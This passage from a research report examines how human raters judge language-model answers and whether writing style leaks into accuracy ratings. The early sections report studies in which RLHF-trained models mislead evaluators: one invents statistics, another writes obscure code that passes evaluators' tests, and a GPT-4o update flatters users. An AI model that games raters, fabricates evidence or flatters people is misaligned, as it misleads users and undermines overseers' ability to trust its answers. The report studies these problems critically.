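Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training has this effect on real evaluators. They compared the same model before and after RLHF, which avoids the main weakness of Hosking and colleagues' comparison between Llama 2 and a different model. They used two tasks:

- **Reading:** The model saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
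- **Programming:** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own.

Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, without using a reward model. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

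| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns give the false-positive rate, how often evaluators judged a wrong answer to be right. In the first row, evaluators caught at most 59% of wrong answers before training and at most 35% after it. These are upper limits because an evaluator who was unsure counted as not approving.

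Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's arguments were often more convincing. After RLHF, the model was more likely to stick to one answer, whereas before it had sometimes drifted into defending the other. In an answer about open-access publishing, it invented statistics on the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

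The programs misled people in a different way, because they became harder to read after training. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. An answer that isn't well written can still look right if it happens to pass the checks people have time to make.

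As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The harm therefore seems to come from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Problems with the experiment

The reading results are less convincing than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program had cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, without any of the story. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it,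 so the language model could raise its score mainly by arguing persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. With enough information, the same kind of reward raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

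The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation in the rerun, so it is unclear whether people would also approve more of the new model's remaining errors. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline, which may also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

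The programming experiment had milder flaws. The training program cut short the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems, and the 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of its effect. The programming result is therefore more reliable, but its reward came from two automatic tests rather than raters' scores, so it shows that a model can learn to pass easy checks, not that it can learn from raters.

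The original researchers replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They argued that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long reference, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. This fairly describes some rating work, but it makes the experiment an extreme case, because the reward model had no access to the evidence, whereas real raters catch some errors. The reading results show what training can do when the reward contains almost no information about truth, but not how much a typical set of ratings would mislead a model.

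### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An approval signal can outweigh other checks, even in a commercial model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please the user. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

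In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, parts of which are quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

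OpenAI's tests before release had also missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, explains that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, but none that explicitly mentioned sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their reactions.

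This case concerned flattery, and the feedback came from ordinary users instead of hired raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up may be reacting to agreement or praise, which is a different problem from approving a polished factual error. In both cases, a single approval signal doesn't record why someone liked the answer. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt Wen's reading results, accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they think feedback from hired raters may work differently.

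The timing and behaviour of the update are well documented, but the explanation is OpenAI's own. Outsiders can't test it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal and checking whether the flattery disappears.

### Other causes of confident errors

Models would make confident errors even if nobody rated their answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point to two other causes: pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, and tests that reward guessing.

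Pretraining works best for patterns that occur often. Correct spelling appears millions of times in the training data, but the opening year of a particular village school may appear only once or never. The model can still produce a year that fits the sentence. Because most texts state such facts plainly, the invented year is likely to sound as confident as a real one.

Tests can then reward a model for guessing instead of answering "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". Developers who use such tests to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" would score higher. A better rating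 form wouldn't change this incentive, because these tests don't use raters.

Wen and colleagues' results on the reading task fit this wider explanation. Even before RLHF, their model invented evidence, and evaluators approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. RLHF then made such errors more convincing.

Automatic fact-checking can create bad incentives too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several methods of training models with rewards meant to improve accuracy. One reward rose when the model added true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims. Other rewards favoured length, formatting or brevity over accuracy as measured by independent tests.

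## Can raters keep writing and accuracy apart on two scales?

One way to improve on a single score is to have raters score writing quality and factual accuracy separately. The developer, rather than each rater, then decides how much each score counts. Raters don't get better at noticing errors, but those they do notice count for more.

In the earlier example, answer A is polished but wrong (5 for writing, 1 for accuracy) and answer B is plain but right (3 and 5). On a separate accuracy scale, everyone gives B 5. Raters who notice A's error give A 1 and those who miss it give A 5, so A averages 5 − 4d, where d is the share of raters who notice it. If only one rater in five notices the error, A averages 4.2 and B wins, because the raters who miss it score the two answers equally. On the overall score, three raters in four had to notice the error for B to win.

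This works only if raters leave the writing out of their accuracy ratings. Suppose instead that each point an answer loses for writing also costs it h points for accuracy. B is two points short on writing, so its accuracy rating falls to 5 − 2h, and it beats A only if

d > h / 2

If h is 0, one rater who notices the error is enough. If h is 0.5, more than a quarter of raters must notice it, and if h is 1, more than half. A second scale is therefore less useful the more the first one influences its ratings.

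### The halo effect

Psychologists have known for over a century that raters struggle to judge separate traits independently. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike discussed a 1915 study that rated employees of two large companies on intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other traits. The ratings of different traits were very highly correlated, and the correlations were very similar in size. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of each employee as generally rather good or rather inferior, and let that impression influence their rating of every trait.

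He found the same pattern in military ratings, where he thought the correlations were "too high and too even". Ratings of physique correlated with ratings of other qualities at 0.31, 0.39 and 0.28. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats his figures for one judge, whose ratings of 137 cadets on different qualities correlated at 0.51, 0.58 and 0.64. The textbook calls this the halo effect and explains that a judge who likes someone tends to rate that person high on every favourable ability, while a judge who dislikes them does the reverse.

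The evenness of the correlations matters as much as their size. Intelligence and technical skill may well go together, so a high correlation between them is no surprise. There is less reason to expect physique to correlate with the other traits. If all the pairs correlate to about the same degree, raters seem to be scoring every trait from one general impression.

Raters of model answers can also form a general impression from a tidy layout, a friendly opening or a clumsy first sentence, and let it influence their accuracy ratings.

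### Why a high correlation isn't proof

Thorndike had to infer the halo effect from correlations because he had no independent measure of how intelligent or reliable the employees were. But ratings can also correlate because the qualities themselves do. Suppose half the answers in a batch come from a strong model and deserve 5 on both scales, while the other half come from a weak model and deserve 2 on both. Raters who judged each quality perfectly would produce a correlation of 1 between the scales, with no halo effect. Psychologists distinguish this true overlap from the illusory overlap that raters add.

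A low correlation doesn't prove that raters kept the scales apart either. People who click at random produce a correlation close to zero, and people who are merely inconsistent weaken whatever correlation is there. If their inconsistencies on the two scales are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers rather than chance. If two qualities truly correlate at 0.8 and each scale has a reliability of 0.5, the ratings will correlate at only 0.4. Noise lowers the correlation and the halo effect raises it, so the correlation alone doesn't show how large either effect is. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies in which ratings correlated less than the qualities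 themselves did.

Such a figure is hard to interpret. Suppose an online encyclopedia asks readers to rate its articles on separate scales for sourcing and readability, and to tick a box if they know the topic well. If the articles' average ratings on the two scales correlate at 0.68, each could account for a little under half of the variation in the other (0.68² ≈ 0.46).

Some of that overlap would probably be real, because an article that many people have worked on is likely to have both more references and better prose than one somebody wrote in an afternoon. Some of it might also come from readers who liked an article and gave it high marks for everything.

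The figure also compares the average ratings of articles, not the ratings of individual readers. Averaging removes the halo that comes from individual readers' moods, because generous and stern moods cancel out once enough people have rated the article. But an impression that most readers share, such as that a long article with a neat layout must be good, stays in the average however many people rate it.

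Good sourcing also differs from accuracy. Readers can judge sourcing from the page, for example by noticing that an article has 40 footnotes, more easily than they can judge whether its claims are true. They should therefore find it easier to separate sourcing from readability than factual accuracy from writing quality.

The box that readers tick to say they know the topic could help explain the correlation, but an average over all readers mixes those who ticked it with those who didn't. A useful comparison would calculate the correlation separately for each group on the same articles. If it were lower among readers who ticked the box, knowing a subject might help people tell good sourcing from good prose. The articles should be the same because people who call themselves experts may choose different ones to rate.

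### Changing one quality at a time

An experiment can settle what a correlation can't. Researchers take an answer, make the writing worse without changing any of its claims, and show the two versions to different raters. If the accuracy ratings fall, the writing must have caused it. The size of the leak is then

h = change in accuracy rating / change in writing rating

For example, if clumsier wording lowers the writing rating from 4 to 2 and the accuracy rating from 4.5 to 3.5, h is 0.5. The reverse test is to change one fact, such as a boiling point from 78 °C to 87 °C, keep the wording the same, and see whether the writing rating falls.

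Hosking and colleagues came close to this design when they swapped answers between prompts. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in an answer merely because it belonged to a different prompt, but those answers were irrelevant rather than badly written. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied grammar, length and facts, then checked whether separate scales changed the judgments.

They started with 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 versions. There were six kinds of answer, each in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50:

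- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error, such as an invented name or a wrong number
- an answer with about three minor errors
- an answer with about three major errors, meaning false facts or bad advice
- a correct answer with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- a correct answer with the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner

The researchers read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 hadn't made the requested mistakes. Some of the major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress.

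Judges then compared the versions two at a time and could call a tie. Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons. The researchers recruited 377 workers on Mechanical Turk, and 20 people they called experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 also acted as a judge, and so did Anthropic's Claude-1 in the first round.

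In the first round, judges picked the better answer overall. In the second, they chose separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Language covered clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone, so it was close to what this report calls writing quality. Accuracy covered logical consistency as well as facts.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings using Elo, a system from chess. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, Elo converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. Every version starts at 1,000, and a version with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

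| Version of the answer | Crowd: overall | Crowd: accuracy | Experts: overall | Experts: accuracy | GPT-4: overall | GPT-4: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1044 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 955 | 832 | 787 | 710 | 746 |
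| Grammatical errors, long | 1015 | 1015 | 1108 | 1076 | 771 | 1018 |

GPT-4's ratings changed greatly when it judged accuracy on a separate scale. For overall quality, it rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones (1,206 to 1,096), but for accuracy it rated the short correct answers well above the long ones (1,158 to 993). It also rated long answers with major factual errors above long answers with bad grammar for overall quality (861 to 771), but below them for accuracy (794 to 1,018).

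The crowdworkers' accuracy ratings nearly matched their overall ratings. None of the five in the table differed by more than 35 points. Crowdworkers still rated the long answers with several minor errors as more accurate than the short correct ones, and they rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as accurate as short answers with no errors (963).

The experts had less to correct, since they had already rated answers with bad grammar well above answers with major factual errors in the first round. Separate scales did little to change that order. But length also misled the experts, who rated long answers with several minor errors about as accurate as short correct ones.

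### Missed errors or leaking style?

The crowd's results have two possible explanations. Workers may have missed the factual errors and so had nothing to record on the accuracy scale. They could submit a verdict after 20 seconds, which isn't long enough to check three claims. Or they may have let the writing affect their accuracy ratings. The answers with grammatical mistakes help distinguish these explanations, because they were supposed to contain no factual errors to miss.

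| Judge | Language rating lost through bad grammar | Accuracy rating lost through bad grammar | Accuracy loss divided by language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 45 | 41 | 0.91 |
| Experts | 117 | 104 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 855 | 182 | 0.21 |

Human raters marked answers down for bad grammar almost as much on accuracy as on language. On the accuracy scale, the crowd took off 41 points for bad grammar but only 20 for several minor factual errors. The last column is a rough estimate of h. If h were 0.91 in the invented example, answer B would need about 46% of raters to notice A's error. That is down from 75% on the overall score, but still far more than the few it would need if writing quality didn't affect accuracy scores.

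Each of these estimates is weak evidence on its own. A lead of 41 points means winning only about 56% of comparisons. The experts' sample of 200 comparisons included each version about 33 times, so a gap of 100 points could be due to chance. Elo points also measure how an answer compares with the others, not its score out of 5.

GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch instead of editing the correct one, so the content changed along with the writing. On stress, for example, the correct answer recommended a healthy diet and relaxation, while the one with grammatical mistakes also advised people to avoid caffeine, alcohol and nicotine. Some sentences in the learner's English were so garbled that a judge might reasonably have been unsure what they claimed. A lower accuracy rating could therefore reflect different or unclear content as well as a halo effect.

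Factual errors also lowered the scores for language. GPT-4 took 406 points off long answers with major errors for accuracy and 420 for language, although their grammar was fine. The experts took off 217 for accuracy and 99 for language. Tone might explain part of the lower language scores, because an answer that recommends "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga, sounds silly as well as being wrong. Still, GPT-4's success on the accuracy scale doesn't mean that it judged every quality separately.

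GPT-4 also had an easier task. The researchers gave it each question in a separate query, so it didn't have its answer about language in front of it when it judged accuracy. People answered all three questions on the same form. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 was better at separating the qualities or benefited from judging them one at a time.

Wu and Aji found that adding an accuracy question to a quick comparison did not make crowdworkers judge accuracy separately. This supports a narrower conclusion than one of their headings, "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", because it leaves open how crowdworkers would do with more time, a source to consult, or answers in which the mistakes were easier to find.

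### Fluency and adequacy in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced the same question long before anyone rated chatbots. A translation can read well and mean the wrong thing, or read badly and keep the meaning. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, developed two five-point scales to record the difference:

| Score | Adequacy: how much of the meaning the translation keeps | Fluency: how good the English is |
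|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless |
| 4 | Most | Good |
| 3 | Much | Non-native |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Judges rated adequacy against a human reference translation, so they didn't need to understand the original. By 2007 the pair of scales was standard. Philipp Koehn (2007), in *Evaluating Evaluation*, calls it the traditional measure and lists three series of evaluations that had used it.

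In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), Koehn and his colleagues tested the method itself. They collected over 81,000 judgments from more than 100 people, who scored and ranked the output of competing translation systems. Fluency and adequacy scores correlated so highly that the researchers thought "the distinction might be false". They suspected that people have trouble separating the two.

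The correlation alone can't establish this, because the systems of 2007 often garbled grammar and meaning together, so even a perfect judge would have given many sentences low scores on both scales. But some sentences deserved different scores on the two scales. In one example from the paper, a German question asks whether the United States can sustain its occupation of Iraq if it cannot provide basic services. One system's translation began "The US can maintain its occupation, if they cannot offer", which is readable but turns the question into a claim. Another began "Can the US their occupation sustained", which is poor English but keeps the question. A rater giving one overall score could rate these two equally, while separate scores could show which one had lost the meaning.

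A second doubt concerned consistency. Two judges gave a sentence the same fluency score 40% of the time and the same adequacy score 38% of the time. The researchers assumed that judges choosing among five scores would agree 20% of the time by chance. They then calculated kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fluency this gives

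(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

| Task | Kappa between two judges | Kappa for one judge repeating the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy score | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Ranking whole sentences | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Ranking highlighted phrases | 0.540 | 0.738 |

The judges had no instructions on how to measure meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next. Many made up their own rules or used the scales only to rank translations. When the researchers turned the scores into rankings, agreement between judges rose a little, to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy.

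Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing both scales with rankings, which were also faster, since judges took 20 seconds to rank a sentence and 26 seconds to score it for fluency and adequacy. This is good advice for someone who wants to know which system is better overall, but an overall ranking combines fluency and adequacy again. Judges can also agree on an order because they all prefer the translation that reads well, so their agreement doesn't show that they are judging the right quality.

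Some of the paper's other results suggest that the two scales did record different things. The researchers compared the human scores with Bleu, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. For translations out of English, the correlation with Bleu was 0.657 for adequacy and 0.445 for fluency. The two figures should have been closer if raters had entered the same opinion twice. They were closer for translations into English, at 0.690 for adequacy and 0.722 for fluency. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers few systems and the researchers didn't test the differences for significance.

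Researchers kept the idea of judging meaning separately. Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* describes a method that Meta published in 2022, with Koehn again on the team. People focus on whether a translation means the same as the original. The method puts adequacy ahead of fluency instead of using a general ranking.

### Seven ways to rate a political claim

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) were more successful at getting different ratings on different scales, but for factual claims. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers to rate 180 statements by American and Australian politicians that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Ten workers rated each statement.

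A worker first rated the statement's overall truthfulness and had to cite as evidence a web page found through a search engine that excluded the fact-checkers' own sites. The worker then rated seven more qualities from −2 to +2: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness, and informativeness.

Comprehensibility, which the form defined as being understandable and readable, is the closest of these to writing quality. The researchers measured its correlation with overall truthfulness using Kendall's τ, which is the share of statement pairs that the two scales put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the average ratings, τ was 0.30 for the American statements and 0.27 for the Australian ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.30 means that the statement rated more comprehensible was also rated more truthful in 65% of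 pairs, compared with an expected 50% for unrelated scales.

Truthfulness correlated much more strongly with the speaker's trustworthiness, at 0.60 and 0.56. Workers' opinion of the speaker may have influenced how they rated the claim, or vice versa. Correctness correlated even more strongly with overall truthfulness, as expected, since the two questions are almost the same.

Soprano and colleagues conclude that the seven qualities are independent and that none is redundant. As further evidence, they report that only 12% of workers used the same label for all eight ratings of a statement, excluding the rating of their confidence in their own knowledge. This rules out a halo effect so strong that most workers gave every quality the same label. It is weaker evidence of careful judgment, because random clicking would also produce varied labels. Someone clicking at random on eight five-point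 scales would give the same label throughout only about once in 78,000 tries.

Some of the low correlations may reflect noise instead of separate judgments, because workers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.02 to 0.08 on the various scales across all the statements. The average ratings do contain information, since overall truthfulness tended to rise with the fact-checkers' verdicts. But the fact-checkers didn't rate the other qualities, so there are no expert ratings to check those scales against. The comprehensibility ratings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with ten standard readability formulas. Soprano and colleagues think people pick up something the formulas miss, but inconsistent ratings would produce the same result.

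The extra scales also added little to the estimate of truth. The researchers used the fact-checkers' verdicts to set each quality's weight, which a project without those verdicts couldn't do. Even so, the weighted combination matched the verdicts no better than the single rating of overall truthfulness. In a second attempt, machine-learning programs did slightly better with the seven scales than with overall truthfulness alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

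These workers had help that Wu and Aji's crowd lacked, because they rated short statements instead of paragraphs and had to give a source for their truthfulness rating. On average they spent 85 seconds on overall truthfulness and less than ten on each of the other scales. If their truthfulness ratings depended less on readability, searching for a source may be part of the reason.

### Content and presentation in answers built from sources

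A larger and more recent crowd study, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), looked at whole answers. It studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant documents and then writes an answer that cites them. For each of 65 topics, people wrote an essay, a news-style text and a bulleted list, and GPT-4o did the same. Each of the six answers was about 250 words long.

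The researchers recruited 420 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, to compare the answers in pairs. Five people judged each pair on seven questions, including which answer better addressed the query, which was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic, which explained things in more detail, and which was better overall. This produced 47,320 judgments.

Ratings of content correlated more closely with each other than with ratings of presentation. Kendall's τ was highest, at 0.57, between covering more aspects and explaining in more detail. Both of these coverage questions also correlated fairly closely with answering the query (0.42 and 0.46), but only weakly with being easier to follow (0.18 and 0.20). Thorndike's correlations, by contrast, were "too even". If one general impression had produced all the ratings, questions about content should have correlated about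 as closely with questions about presentation as with each other.

The three formats also provide a rough experiment. People and GPT-4o wrote about the same topics from the same documents in each format, so comparing essays with lists shows what happens when the presentation changes a great deal. The researchers ranked the six answers on each topic, with grades from 6 for the best to 1 for the worst.

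| Answers | Average grade for answering the query | Average grade for being easy to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by people | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Lists by people | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Essays by GPT-4o | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Lists by GPT-4o | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Lists scored much higher than essays for ease of following, but about the same for how well they answered the query. Among people's answers, lists scored 1.5 higher for ease and 0.3 lower for answering the query. Among GPT-4o's answers, they scored 2.3 higher for ease and 0.4 higher for answering the query. The lists and essays didn't have identical content, so this isn't a clean test, but if easy reading strongly influenced how raters judged the rest of an answer, it should have raised both grades.

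Agreement was low at first, with an average alpha of 0.19. Gienapp and colleagues then estimated each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised the average to 0.41. Removing workers who seem unreliable tends to raise agreement whether or not the remaining workers are right. When workers scored answers one at a time on four-point scales, the average was only 0.21 after a similar correction. Three members of the research team also judged 30 of the hardest pairs and barely agreed (0.03), because some answers were too similar to separate.

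None of the seven questions was about factual accuracy. The one labelled "topical correctness" asked only which response answered the query better. The researchers left out factual correctness because judging it would have required a detailed comparison of each answer with its sources. Their workers separated qualities that a reader can see by comparing two responses, without checking sources.

Raters therefore do judge qualities separately on separate scales when they can see the difference, as they can with layout and coverage. They usually can't judge factual accuracy from the text alone. When raters had a search engine and a single claim to check, their truthfulness ratings correlated only weakly with readability, although noise may partly explain this. When raters quickly compared whole answers, as in Wu and Aji's study, their accuracy ratings mostly repeated their general impressions.

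## What helps raters judge accuracy independently of style?

A separate accuracy scale lets raters record that an answer is wrong, but they can still fill it in from a general impression after a quick read. Developers can change the judgment itself by giving raters less to judge at once and more evidence, or by having someone else judge accuracy. These measures all take time or money. Most studies have tested whether ratings become more consistent or more accurate, not whether style in particular loses its influence.

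### Checking one claim at a time

A rater can split an answer into separate claims, mark each one true or false, and use the share of true claims as the accuracy score. Suppose someone asks a model what to take for a cold, and it replies:

> Paracetamol lowers a fever and eases a sore throat. Adults can take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, leaving at least one hour between doses. A cold and flu sachet also helps clear a blocked nose, and adults can take one up to four times a day.

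| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Paracetamol lowers a fever | True |
| Paracetamol eases a sore throat | True |
| Adults can take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day | True |
| Adults should leave at least one hour between doses | False (it should be four hours) |
| A cold and flu sachet helps to clear a blocked nose | True |
| Adults can take one sachet up to four times a day | True |

Five of the six claims are true, so the reply scores 83%. A rater reading the reply as a whole could easily miss the mistake, because the sentence is clear and the surrounding advice sounds sensible. A rater working from the list has to decide whether "one hour" is right.

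Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting answers in this way so that ease of reading affects the verdict less, but they don't test whether it does. The best evidence is about agreement between raters. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of checking 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers against the original texts. In one, three people scored each summary as a whole. In the other, three people judged whether the original supported each clause, and the score was the share they found supported. With clause-by-clause judging, the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers.

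Part of that drop may come from how the scores are calculated. Two raters who each reject 2 clauses out of 20 both give 90%, even if they reject different clauses. The two methods also ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to know which system was best would have reached the same conclusion with either method.

A list of claims also misses problems with the answer as a whole. The reply about colds doesn't mention that many cold and flu sachets contain paracetamol. The claims about tablets and sachets are each true, but someone who followed both could take twice the maximum daily dose. The reply's emphasis is also misleading, because it discusses only medicines when most colds clear up without any. The score gives every claim equal weight, so the dangerous mistake about doses lowers it no more than a mistake about sore throats would. Raters could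 finish by judging whether the whole reply would mislead someone, but that judgement would again rely on the general impression that the list was meant to avoid.

Checking claims is also slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to research single sentences from answers by Google's language model Gemini. These raters judged about 25 sentences an hour and got 75.1% right. At that speed, a ten-sentence answer would take 24 minutes, whereas the crowdworkers who looked for errors in Hosking and colleagues' study typically spent less than three minutes on two whole answers.

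Krishna and colleagues found that checking a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking every clause (Kendall's τ of 0.89). Checking half reduces the work of comparing systems, but it is riskier for finding errors, because a rater who checks half the claims will miss a single false claim half the time.

### Asking for a source and allowing "cannot tell"

Raters who must cite a source for each verdict can't rely on their impression alone, and reviewers can later see the basis for each verdict. Jain and colleagues required sources from the people who wrote example fact-checks for training an AI fact-checker. The form accepted a fact-check only if the explanation of each claim cited evidence and every quotation matched the search results word for word. Soprano and colleagues also required workers to cite a web page when they rated political claims. Neither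 study compared ratings with and without this requirement, so it is unclear how much it helps. Even an accurate quotation can come from an unreliable site or have little to do with the claim.

Raters who can't find a source have to guess if the form offers only "true" and "false". A "cannot tell" option keeps those guesses out of the average. In the earlier example, two of the ten raters notice the error in answer A and give it 1 for accuracy, while the other eight give it 5. If six of those eight choose "cannot tell" instead, two 1s and two 5s remain, and the average falls from 4.2 to 3.0.

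A "cannot tell" option works only if the raters who missed the error realise that they don't know. It also leaves the developer with four ratings instead of ten, and some raters may choose it to avoid looking anything up. Jain and colleagues offered the option "Can't confidently assess", but asked raters to try not to use it and counted it as a wrong answer.

Even with a source, "is it true?" can be hard to answer consistently. Developers need a procedure that is practical, leads different people to the same score, and favours better answers once a model trains on the scores. Elangovan and colleagues use an example from image labelling to show how an apparently simple question can be ambiguous. A worker asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may not know whether the dog has to be a real animal, or whether a wolf counts. The claim that a cold and flu sachet clears a blocked nose is similarly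 ambiguous, because some sachets contain a decongestant and others don't.

Raters also need to know how to judge a claim when there is no evidence either way. Krishna and colleagues counted a statement as an error if the original text contradicted it or didn't support it. Jain and colleagues told raters that a claim was accurate if no reputable source contradicted it. If a model invents the opening year of a village school, and nobody has published the real one, the invented year is an error under the first definition but accurate under the second. Training on the second definition could reward inventions too obscure for anyone to contradict, while training on the first could penalise true statements that nobody has written down. Jain and colleagues also let raters mark a claim "Unsupported", which they counted as inaccurate, but raters had to decide when to use it.

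Elangovan and colleagues describe a way to find such problems early. Before the main rating begins, workers look for ambiguous examples, and the organisers label a few of them and add them to the instructions. But the extra examples make the instructions longer, and raters work more slowly and less consistently when they can't remember the rules.

### Leaving style to someone else

A developer can also have one group rate writing quality and another rate factual accuracy. The accuracy raters then have no writing score to match theirs to. But they still read the prose, which can impress them, and each answer needs twice as many readers. Having a language model rate the style removes the need for the extra readers and leaves people more time to check facts.

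Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to rate fluency and relevance with separate instructions for each. They had altered several language models to make their writing sound less like typical AI text, and wanted to know whether it was still readable and relevant to the prompt. Claude compared texts in pairs and scored each text from 1 to 5. For fluency, the researchers told it to ignore accuracy, relevance, persuasiveness and length, and explained that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." They had it judge every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever text came first.

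One of the researchers then rated 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which text. The researcher favored the same models as Claude in all six comparisons, but some of the gaps were much smaller. For example, Claude scored ordinary chat models 1.69 points higher for fluency than the same models before they were trained as assistants, while the researcher scored them 0.86 higher. Claude may overrate the polished style that such training produces, but one person's ratings of 20 pairs are too few to tell.

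The check also didn't test whether Claude ignored false claims. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 gave lower language scores to answers with major factual errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a much newer model and had more explicit instructions, but it may not have followed them.

### Having specialists mark each error

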